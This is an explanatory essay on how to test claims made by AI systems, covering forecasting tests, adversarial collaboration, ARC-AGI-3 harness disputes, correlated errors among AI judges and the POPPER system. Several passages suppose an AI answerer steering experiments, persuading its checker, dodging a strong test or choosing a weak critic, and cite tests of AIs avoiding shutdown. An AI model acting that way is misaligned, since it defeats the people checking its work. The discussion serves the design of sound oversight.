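A blind prediction contest needs a result that is available soon and doesn't depend on the contestants. A claim that an alloy will last forty years in a reactor would take too long to check. The enzyme company would have trouble keeping the result independent if its chemists followed the AI's advice on how to run the heat test, because the AI could then influence both the prediction and the outcome.

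The questions also have to resemble those that people will later ask. CASP's questions are the structures that laboratories happen to be working on, and for CASP17 the organisers looked for hard ones. CASP17's average scores therefore can't be compared directly with those of earlier rounds, and they may understate how well a method does on ordinary proteins. Small numbers of targets add to the uncertainty. A group that avoids poor scores on five of eight antibody targets could have a true success rate from about 24% to 91%.

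Even with a perfect sample, a contest measures how often a method is right and can't establish whether a particular claim is true. If 70% of the AI's predictions about mutants have been right, the chemists have a good prior for its next one, but they still need to heat the tubes to test that prediction before they build a production line.

Blind prediction contests are least suited to testing claims about causes, because a correct prediction can come from a wrong explanation. The AI that wrongly credited salt bridges with protecting the enzyme could still predict every salt-bridge mutant correctly, and the contest format doesn't ensure that organisers include a stiff loop without a salt bridge. Similarly, a program that accurately predicts which patients recover may be picking out the healthier ones, so its success doesn't show that the drug works. Organisers can reduce this problem by assigning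 changes at random, such as giving the drug to randomly chosen patients, and asking contestants to predict the result of each change. They still have to think of changes for which the competing explanations lead to different predictions.

### Passing without knowing anything

CASP entrants predict a definite shape, but many questions have only probable answers. In forecasting tournaments, people and AI systems give probabilities for events such as elections, and the organisers wait for the outcomes. One common check is calibration. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days to which they give a 30% chance of rain. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass this check in the long run, whatever the weather.

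A predictable forecaster could fail badly if it rained whenever the forecast was below 50% and stayed dry otherwise. To avoid this, Foster and Vohra's forecaster keeps track of its past errors and sometimes picks at random between neighbouring numbers, such as 49% and 51%. As long as the weather doesn't depend on the random pick, the errors at each number even out.

Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that the problem goes far beyond calibration. His result applies to any test that ends on a fixed date and has at least a 95% chance of passing a forecaster who states the true probabilities, whatever those are. Such a test can be treated as a game in which an opponent chooses the weather, possibly at random, and the forecaster tries to pass.

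1. If the forecaster knew the probabilities the opponent was using, it could announce them and pass at least 95% of the time.
2. The opponent therefore has no way of choosing the weather that would hold such a forecaster below 95%.
3. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, it makes no difference in a game of this kind which side has to reveal its probabilities first. So the forecaster has a random way of choosing forecasts that passes at least 95% of the time against any weather at all.

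The forecaster in the third step needs to know the test but doesn't need to know anything about the weather. In 2008 Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests with no end date whose verdict depends only on the forecasts and outcomes so far. They also showed that a test can avoid this result by using what the forecaster would have predicted if events had gone differently. That has limited use in practice, because real contests end and Sandroni's first result then applies.

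These theorems assume that the test is fair to a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, even if the truth is a coin toss. CASP is not fair in this sense, because a predictor who honestly replied that a thousand shapes were equally likely would fail, as would an ignorant one who chose a shape at random. The theorems also allow the weather to follow any pattern, and they show that a winning strategy exists but not that anyone could compute it. Lance Fortnow and Vohra later constructed a test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by solving problems believed to be too hard for any computer.

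They also assume that the tester judges one forecaster alone. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. An ignorant forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain every day. An informed one gives 60% on 40 of the days, 24 of which are wet, and 10% on the other 60, six of which are wet. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores differ. The Brier score is the average squared gap between each forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), so lower is better. The ignorant forecaster scores 0.21 and the informed one scores 0.15.

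Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proved in 2008 that comparing likelihoods can work even against an ignorant forecaster who knows the test. The tester computes a likelihood ratio from the probabilities the two forecasters gave to everything that happened. In the rain example, about 20 days is typically enough to favour the informed forecaster by 20 to 1. As with the chemists' stopping rule, the ignorant forecaster has at most a one in 20 chance of ever being ahead by that much, however cleverly it picks its forecasts. It can avoid falling behind only by making nearly the same forecasts as its rival, so the organisers should keep entries sealed until everyone has submitted.

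The comparison works only if at least one forecaster is well informed. Otherwise, the tester learns which one did better but not whether either is well informed. The company should compare the AI with predictors that work differently, such as an established program and a chemist's rule of thumb, because two copies of the same AI would make the same mistakes and neither would score worse than the other.

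## Tests designed by or with sceptics

A well-informed rival can expose an ignorant forecaster by making better forecasts. When people disagree about a single claim, a rival can also help design the test. In 1988 the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez planned experiments together to find out why their results on goal-setting differed, with help from a neutral colleague, Edwin Locke. Daniel Kahneman, who didn't know of their work, later developed a similar method and named it adversarial collaboration. In such a study, the opponents agree on a design and state in advance which results would count against each of them.

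Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, recommend roughly these steps.

1. Someone who wants to attack a rival's work proposes a joint study instead. If the disagreement is deep, they ask a trusted colleague to act as arbiter.
2. The two sides agree on a first experiment. Each names results that would change its mind at least a little, and explains how it would interpret results it doesn't expect. The arbiter records this, so that nobody can later misremember it.
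3. They accept beforehand that the first experiment will be inconclusive, and let each side propose another once the results are in.
4. The arbiter controls the data, and can publish with one side if the other refuses to cooperate.
5. Everyone signs one article. If they still disagree, each side writes its own discussion, at a length fixed in advance.

### Why opponents can agree on a fair test

An answerer biased towards acceptance of its claim would favour the chemists' weak heat test, which 95% of true claims and 80% of false ones pass. A sceptic who wants the claim rejected might favour a harsh test that only 10% of true claims and 1% of false ones pass. Failing the harsh test would lower the claim's probability only from 30% to 28%, so a failure would be about as uninformative as a pass on the weak test.

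If the answerer and the sceptic have to agree on a test, neither gets its favourite. This would apply, for example, if the answerer were 90% sure that its claim is true and the sceptic were 90% sure that the claim is false.

| | Answerer's estimate that the claim will pass | Sceptic's estimate that it will fail |
|---|---|---|
| Weak test | 94% | 19% |
| Harsh test | 9% | 98% |
| Strong test (95% of true claims pass, 5% of false ones) | 86% | 86% |

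Only the strong test gives each side what it sees as a good chance of winning. The argument assumes that both sides believe what they say. An answerer that knew its claim was false would expect to lose the strong test, so it would have to find an excuse to refuse it. The chemists could learn something from that refusal.

A good opponent also offers a rival explanation. In the salt-bridge example, a chemist who thought that stiffening the loop by any means protects the enzyme would probably propose the experiment that the AI had no reason to try.

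### Linda the bank teller

Mellers and colleagues tried the method on a dispute about the Linda problem. People read that Linda is bright, outspoken and concerned with social justice. Many then judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people make this mistake because Linda resembles a feminist. Ralph Hertwig thought some of them read "bank tellers and feminists" as meaning everyone in either group. Hertwig expected the mistake to disappear with the clearer wording "bank tellers and are feminists", and Kahneman expected it to remain.

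Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. Each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fit one description, so nobody could compare the descriptions directly. Some participants also made estimates for unrelated "filler" categories, such as high school teachers.

| Average estimate out of 100 | Experiment 1 (one filler) | Experiment 2 (no filler) | Experiment 3 (five fillers) |
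|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Experiment 1 favoured Kahneman. Hertwig then proposed experiment 2, where the mistake disappeared with his wording, and Kahneman proposed experiment 3, where it came back. If either man had run only his own experiment, he could have honestly reported that it confirmed his view. Together they found that the fillers made the difference, which neither had predicted.

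Both men had also expected a third wording, "bank tellers who are feminists", to remove the mistake, but in experiment 1 it didn't. Their error was visible because they had made their predictions in advance, but an opponent has no reason to challenge an assumption that both sides share.

Afterwards, Kahneman thought two of the three experiments had conclusively refuted Hertwig's explanation, while Hertwig thought it was too early to rule it out. But each conceded that his own theory had limits.

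### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium used the method on a much larger scale to compare two theories of how brain activity produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), people become conscious of a picture when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with help from the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain. According to integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, and the theory's supporters place consciousness mainly at the back of the brain. Leading supporters of both theories signed the plan that Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*.

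*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reported the results. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The viewing time varied because the theories make different predictions about what happens in the brain while a picture stays on the screen. Researchers who backed neither theory measured brain activity in 120 participants with MRI scanners, in 102 with magnetic sensors around the head, and in 34 patients who already had electrodes in their brains.

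| | IIT's prediction | GNWT's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Where activity reveals what a person sees | Back of the brain: confirmed | Prefrontal cortex: confirmed for the type of picture, but not for its orientation |
| When the activity occurs | As long as the picture is visible: confirmed | Bursts when it appears and when it disappears: the second was mostly missing |
| Which areas are active in step | Areas at the back, throughout: not found | Frontal and visual areas, briefly: found |

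Poor instruments are unlikely to explain the missing burst because, as *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out, the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the picture appeared, and other areas responded when it disappeared. GNWT's supporters suggested that participants may have paid little attention to the disappearance. IIT's supporters argued that the electrodes covered too little of the back of the brain to show the synchrony they had predicted.

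IIT's successes were also less impressive than they look in the table. Almost any theory would predict that visual areas, which are at the back of the brain, respond to a picture for as long as somebody looks at it. After the team presented early results in 2023, more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling IIT pseudoscience, partly because they thought the tested predictions didn't follow from its central ideas.

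The consortium declined to name a winner, but it settled some facts. Both sides had agreed on the measurements, so neither could later say that a hostile laboratory had chosen them. Whether a missing burst refutes GNWT depends on other assumptions, such as whether people notice a picture disappearing.

Suppose a supporter is 90% sure of a theory and 80% sure of a side assumption, and the predicted burst must appear if both are right. If it doesn't appear, and that result is equally likely whether the theory, the assumption or both are wrong, the supporter can still be 64% sure of the theory. A supporter who had been 98% sure of the assumption would have to drop to 15%. Arbiters should therefore record each side's confidence in its side assumptions as well as its prediction. Otherwise, an AI whose mutant failed the heat test could claim afterwards that the acidity had been wrong.

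In a later lecture, *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman concluded that "people don't change their minds". *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes a later attempt to make this matter less, in which a consortium registers each theory's predictions and will weigh the results by a Bayesian method chosen beforehand. Supporters of IIT and GNWT have planned further tests in monkeys and mice, according to *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026).

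Such projects take years and cost millions. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* expresses doubt that they can work for a whole field, because each covers only a few theories. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* mentions a review that listed 22 biological theories of consciousness, and comparing every pair would take 231 studies. The enzyme company, which has 1,000 claims to test, could afford such projects only for the few claims on which it plans to spend heavily.

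### ARC-AGI-3

Sceptics of AI companies' claims often build tests without the companies' involvement. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, makes puzzles that are easy for people but hard for AI systems. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes its third set, which consists of 135 simple video games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no explanation of the rules or the goal.

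Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them could finish. An AI's score on each level is roughly

(actions a typical successful person needed ÷ actions the AI needed)²

so an AI that takes ten times as many actions gets 1%. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The same day, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to the benchmark's games and manages the model's memory.

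| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these features preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and summarise long histories.

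OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on the two memory settings it uses in its own products, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

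ARC Prize wanted a common interface because companies can otherwise build human knowledge of the games into the software. In its launch paper, a custom harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. However, Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's complaint. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he says general settings are fair if nobody developed them for the test, every customer can use them, and the settings and cost are clear.

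Both of Astra's scores seem sound, but they support different claims. The 99.9% score is good evidence that Astra, used as OpenAI intends, can learn unfamiliar games of this type. The gain appeared across private games, so it doesn't look like the custom harness's success on a single game. The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models.

OpenAI used the higher figure in a comparison that the evidence doesn't support. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* puts Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a footnote explains that Astra ran with different settings. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the matching figure for Astra is 62.7%. This is a clear case of a weak control, since OpenAI already knew that the older model's score on the public games roughly tripled with the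 better settings.

ARC Prize also departed from its own rules. At launch it said that official scores would not use a harness, but it now publishes results with and without one. It made that change openly and kept the old figure for comparison. Its testing policy also limits the cost of each run to $10,000, but all the Astra runs in the table cost over $17,000.

ARC Prize was more candid about getting a prediction wrong. Its researchers had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games the systems could finish. But with the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

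The test still couldn't settle whether Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president suggesting that people may look back on Astra as the model that reached AGI. ARC Prize says it made clear at launch that even a perfect score wouldn't prove a model had done so. That is reasonable, because real life is much less predictable than these games. But the two sides never agreed on a result that would make either of them concede, which is the second step of an adversarial collaboration.

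### The Illusion of Thinking

A sceptic's test can also be faulty. In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The models solved small versions of four puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew. Many readers took this as proof that such models don't really reason.

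One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* discs, so eight discs take 255 moves and fifteen take 32,767. Apple's researchers asked for every move, so at ten tokens (words or pieces of words) per move, the answer for fifteen discs would need about 330,000 tokens. The limit was 64,000.

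Alex Lawsen made this objection in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written with the AI model Claude. When asked instead for a program that prints the moves, models could write one for fifteen discs. Lawsen also pointed out a worse mistake in another puzzle, where pairs of people cross a river in a boat that holds three. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs, but Apple's researchers still counted the models' answers as failures. An ordinary search program would have revealed this, as a planted control would in the heat test.

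The critics were partly wrong too. Lawsen later said that the reply had started as a joke and contained errors. The token limit can't explain failures on the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes only about 2,600 tokens to solve. In a replication, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable river crossings, and the models solved some with more than 100 pairs. But models still began to fail at around eight discs on the Tower of Hanoi, even when they could give the moves in stages.

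Part of the dispute was about what counted as success. A model that gets each move of the Tower of Hanoi right 99.9% of the time has a 77% chance of completing eight discs without a mistake and a 36% chance of completing ten. Sceptics can attribute the mistakes to a failure of reasoning, and defenders to occasional slips in a long, repetitive task. If the two sides had planned the test together, the defenders could have objected to the token limit and the impossible river-crossing puzzles before anyone ran it, and both sides could have decided how to score a slip.

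### Disagreement about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, organised an eight-week adversarial collaboration with 22 participants on whether AI threatens humanity. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The concerned group's median estimate was a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) by 2100. The median was 0.12% in the sceptical group, mostly people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

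Neither group moved much towards the other. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' own estimates implied that learning the answer would narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point on average.

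This result is disappointing but useful, because both sides now have reason to expect that no event they could think of will settle the argument before 2030. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with sceptics giving a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity and the concerned group giving 40%. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about timing.

The enzyme company could ask for the same kind of estimate before paying for a test. If the AI and its critic both predict that no result of the proposed heat test would change their conclusions much, the chemists should look for a different test.

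### When there is no informed opponent

Kahneman and Hertwig had both studied people's reasoning for years, but if an AI's claim about an enzyme rests on a feature of protein folding that no chemist knows about, the company testing the claim may find nobody who can propose a serious rival explanation. A sceptic without a rival explanation may simply insist on testing the enzyme at a temperature that no enzyme would survive.

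An uninformed opponent can still make some of the design choices instead of the AI. Any competent chemist can insist on a fresh parent batch, ask the AI what it would say if the mutant failed, and hold the data and act as arbiter. The company should pick this person itself, because an AI that chose its own critic could choose a weak one.

A sceptic who earns a bonus for every claim that fails has a reason to make the test too harsh. The company could instead ask the sceptic to estimate the probability that each mutant will survive an industrial wash, and base the pay on how accurate those estimates are. It could also use a second AI as the sceptic, which might understand the protein as well as the first AI does but might also share its mistakes.

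## Giving the design to a second AI system

If the enzyme company can't find a human sceptic who understands the protein, it could ask a second AI, the designer, to design the test. The designer would choose the experiment, the control and the success criterion before the chemists heat any tubes.

### What to show the designer

The company has to decide how much to tell the designer. If the designer sees only the question (how to make the enzyme withstand hot water), it can write one heat test for all mutants before the answerer replies. The answerer then has no influence on the test, but the test can't target the weak points of a particular claim. Suppose the mutation works by adding a salt bridge. Acidic water can break salt bridges, but a designer that doesn't know about the mutation has no special reason to vary the acidity.

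A designer that sees the claim can think of conditions under which it would fail. If the designer also sees the answerer's reasoning, it can look for the weakest step, but it may pick up the same assumptions. An answerer that is trying to steer the experiments could also write its reasoning to persuade the designer.

Software testing provides some evidence of this risk. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, asked 11 models to write tests for 318 pieces of Java code, each with a known bug and a repaired version. One bug made a function report that two pieces of text differed although both read "abc", because the program stored them in different formats. A model shown the faulty function wrote a test that passed only if the function gave this wrong answer. Overall, models shown buggy code wrote more tests that only the buggy version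 would pass, and fewer that exposed the bug, than models shown the repaired code.

The tests improved when Zhao and colleagues replaced the code with a description of what it was meant to do. Adding the description but keeping the code wasn't enough. So showing the designer the answerer's reasoning and telling it to keep an open mind probably won't help much. Replacing the code isn't a perfect remedy, because a language model wrote the descriptions from the buggy code and sometimes failed to work out the correct behaviour.

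The company could release the information in stages. The designer would write a test from the question alone, add tests after seeing the claim, and add more after seeing the reasoning. If the designer can't remove tests, the answerer can't persuade it to drop a good one. However, more true claims will be rejected, because a claim has to pass every test. If each of three independent tests passes 95% of true claims, only about 86% will pass all three.

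### When both systems miss the same flaw

Suppose the answerer and the designer each overlook a flaw, such as the decay of the parent enzyme in the freezer, 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both overlook it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If their errors always coincide, both overlook it 20% of the time, and the designer adds no protection. Between these extremes,

chance that both overlook it = 0.04 + 0.16 × correlation between their errors

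The company needs the designer most when the answerer has missed something, and in those cases even a moderate correlation between the two systems' misses greatly raises the share of false claims that pass. In the table, 30% of claims are true and 95% of true claims pass. False claims pass 5% of the time if the designer notices the stale batch and 80% of the time if it doesn't.

| Correlation between errors | Both overlook the flaw | Designer overlooks it when the answerer has | Probability of the claim after a pass |
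|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% | 0.67 |
| 0.39 | 10% | 51% | 0.48 |
| 0.56 | 13% | 65% | 0.43 |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 0.34 |

Researchers have measured the two middle correlations. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models gave about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Human annotators did better, with the equivalent of four to six independent votes, though the correct answers also came from a vote of 100 people.

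The figure of 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. These models picked the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time, but tended to fail on the same pairs. Choosing a designer from a different company may not help much, because errors among the six leading models in the study correlated about as strongly between companies (0.42) as among Google's three Gemini models (0.40).

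Earlier work found the same pattern in many more models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two of the 71 models it studied both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they had different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found, among 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes. So when a strong answerer makes a mistake, a strong designer is less likely to catch it than the designer's own accuracy would suggest. Two strong models may still be wrong together less often than two weak ones, because each makes fewer mistakes.

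Even a weaker model can give a useful second opinion. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. Their averages imply that when a leading model is wrong, a small one is also wrong about 43% of the time, and another leading model about half the time. But the small model would raise many false alarms, because it is wrong on a third of all pairs.

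False alarms matter less if the company asks several systems to list possible flaws rather than vote on whether the design is sound. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, compared with 91% for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98%. If only one model flags the freezer batch, a vote would overrule it, but the chemists can check cheaply by making a fresh batch.

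None of these studies measured how often two models overlook the same flaw in a laboratory experiment, so the table is only a rough guide. The company can't find this out by comparing the systems with each other, because an error that every model shares produces no disagreement, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out. Planted controls can still reveal a shared error.

### Models that favour their own answers

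The easiest designer to use would be a second copy of the answerer, which could also judge the result. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote which. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias appeared whether or not the models had a list of scoring criteria, and it was slightly weaker when they were told who wrote each answer.

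A model's apparent preference for its own work may have little to do with the work being its own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, re-examined earlier experiments in which models had preferred their own wrong answers. They replaced each of those answers with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and the judges often preferred that too. On average, the judges' difficulty with hard questions accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. Ansari and colleagues didn't make this comparison, so some of the 1.22 places they reported may have the same cause.

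The cause makes little difference to the company, because a designer that shares the answerer's mistaken idea of how the mutation works will find the claim convincing whoever wrote it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models gained less from checking their own solutions, or those of models in the same family, than from checking solutions from other families. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found comparatively little bias on criteria that were easier to verify. This is a good reason for the designer to set a numerical threshold in advance, so that no model has to judge the result.

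### POPPER and e-values

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, a system in which AI agents design and run tests of a hypothesis that someone else supplies. The hypothesis might be that a certain gene regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune protein. POPPER repeats four steps.

1. A design agent proposes a test of something the hypothesis implies. It can read the column names of the available datasets but not the data, so it can't choose a test by its result.
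2. A relevance checker, also a language model, discards tests that have too little to do with the hypothesis.
3. An execution agent writes a program to run the test and reports a p-value.
4. The system converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by those from earlier tests. It stops when the total is high enough or it runs out of attempts.

An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if there is no effect. It works like the payout on a one-euro bet against "no effect", at odds that don't favour the gambler. Someone who starts with one euro and stakes all their winnings on each new bet has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching ten euros, even if they choose each bet after seeing the last result. POPPER can therefore invent new tests as it goes along and stop at any time. If it accepts a hypothesis only when the combined e-value reaches 10, it should accept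 at most 10% of false ones. The chemists' rule of stopping at a likelihood ratio of 20 works for the same reason.

The conversion in the published example is

e-value = 0.5 ÷ √p

The first test of a gene called ZAP70 gave a p-value of 1, so the total was 0.5. The second gave a p-value of 0.0088, which converts to an e-value of 5.3 and raised the total to 2.67. A third test, for which the paper gives no p-value, seems to have halved the total. The fourth gave a p-value of 0.00047 and brought the total to about 31, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

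Huang and colleagues made false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of real datasets, and set the target at 10%.

| | Questions from six fields | Genes and interleukin-2 | Genes and interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| False hypotheses accepted | 10% | 8% | 9% |
| False hypotheses accepted, no relevance checker | 13% | 34% | 30% |
| True hypotheses accepted | 64% | 58% | 59% |
| True hypotheses accepted, no relevance checker | 61% | 90% | 72% |

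If 30% of hypotheses are true, the interleukin figures imply that an accepted hypothesis has a 75% probability of being true with the checker and 53% without it. Nine human specialists had error rates similar to POPPER's on the interleukin task, though nine is too few for a close comparison. POPPER was almost ten times faster.

The mathematical guarantee holds only if the p-values are valid and every test is relevant, meaning it should find no effect if the hypothesis is false. POPPER can't prove relevance mathematically, so it relies on a language model's judgment. That model rated 85% of a sample of proposed tests as strongly relevant, while human raters gave 77% that rating. When a weaker model, Claude Haiku 3.5, ran the whole system, POPPER accepted 78% of the false interleukin hypotheses.

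A heat test that uses the stale parent batch looks relevant but isn't, because it would find a real difference even if the mutation did nothing. If its p-value is 0.001, the e-value is about 16, and the false claim passes after one test. The measured error rates don't cover this case, because shuffling the data also breaks up misleading patterns like this one. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) adds that POPPER has only analysed existing databases and hasn't run physical experiments.

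The p-values can be wrong too. Misread p-values were the most common cause of failure in POPPER's analysis, at 36%. *Fisher-R1* (2026) describes a case in which a newer model, GPT-5.4, detected outliers in its data but then used a method sensitive to them, which led to a false discovery.

POPPER also tests a claim less harshly than its name suggests. It tries to refute the statement that there is no effect, so every significant result counts in the claim's favour. A result that goes against the claim can at most halve the total. The company would also want a designer that looks for experiments the claim should fail if it is false.

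### What to reward the designer for

A designer trained to get claims rejected would learn to make tests too hard. The harsh heat test, which passes 10% of true claims and 1% of false ones, rejects 963 of the answerer's 1,000 claims, while the strong test, which passes 95% and 5%, rejects 680. A designer that earns a point per rejection will therefore choose the harsh test. If it instead earns a point for each false claim rejected and loses one for each true claim rejected, it scores 423 with the harsh test and 650 with the strong one.

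An AI agent asked to refute a claim may reject it even if it is true, because instructions can change what an agent concludes. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), telling models to look for missing steps in an argument raised the share they caught from 79% to 90%, but also raised the share of sound arguments they wrongly flagged from 20% to 50%. Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same American health survey. The agent asked to find a link between vitamin D and depression found one (p = 0.0006), while the agent asked to find no link found none (p = 0.855).

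The company can properly score the designer only on claims it already knows to be true or false, such as those about mutants it has put through an industrial wash. *Fisher-R1* used a similar method to train an agent to test hypotheses. It generated artificial problems with known answers and rewarded the agent for getting them right, so the agent had nothing to gain from rejecting every hypothesis.

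Two other training methods set AI systems against each other. In debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a judge. In prover-verifier training, one system learns to defend answers and the other learns to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Trust but Verify* (2026) tried the second arrangement without the training, by having one model challenge another's answers. The challenger could catch faulty logic without subject knowledge by requesting a justification for each step. It had more trouble with factual errors that the other model stated confidently, and one challenger, Gemini Flash-Lite, accepted any reply that sounded confident.

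*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore sets a stricter condition. A model can serve as the checker only if its chance of passing a false claim stays below a set limit whatever the other side does. The coin-toss test for graphs meets this condition, but a good average score isn't enough to establish that a language model does. These models also argue about answers rather than choose experiments, so the results are weak evidence of how well a trained designer would do.

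### Letting the answerer propose the tests

The answerer may still be best at identifying where its claim could fail, so it could propose the tests while the designer or the chemists choose which ones to use. POPPER's relevance checker shows that this kind of filtering can work, but filtering can't add tests that the answerer leaves out.

Suppose the answerer proposes 20 experiments, four of which would expose its false claim. If the chemists choose five at random, they have a 72% chance of including at least one of the four. If the answerer leaves those four off its list, the chance is zero. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a checker that was right in all 42 of its trial cases but failed when the model under test gave it the wrong subproblems to check. Whoever chooses the tests should therefore be able to add some, preferably before seeing the answerer's list.

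Someone else should also decide how much evidence is enough. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents looked for ways to forecast investment returns and decided for themselves when they had found one. Their false-positive rates were high. Giving them a significance level reduced false positives, but the agents also missed more real effects. They could also still choose how to carry out the test.
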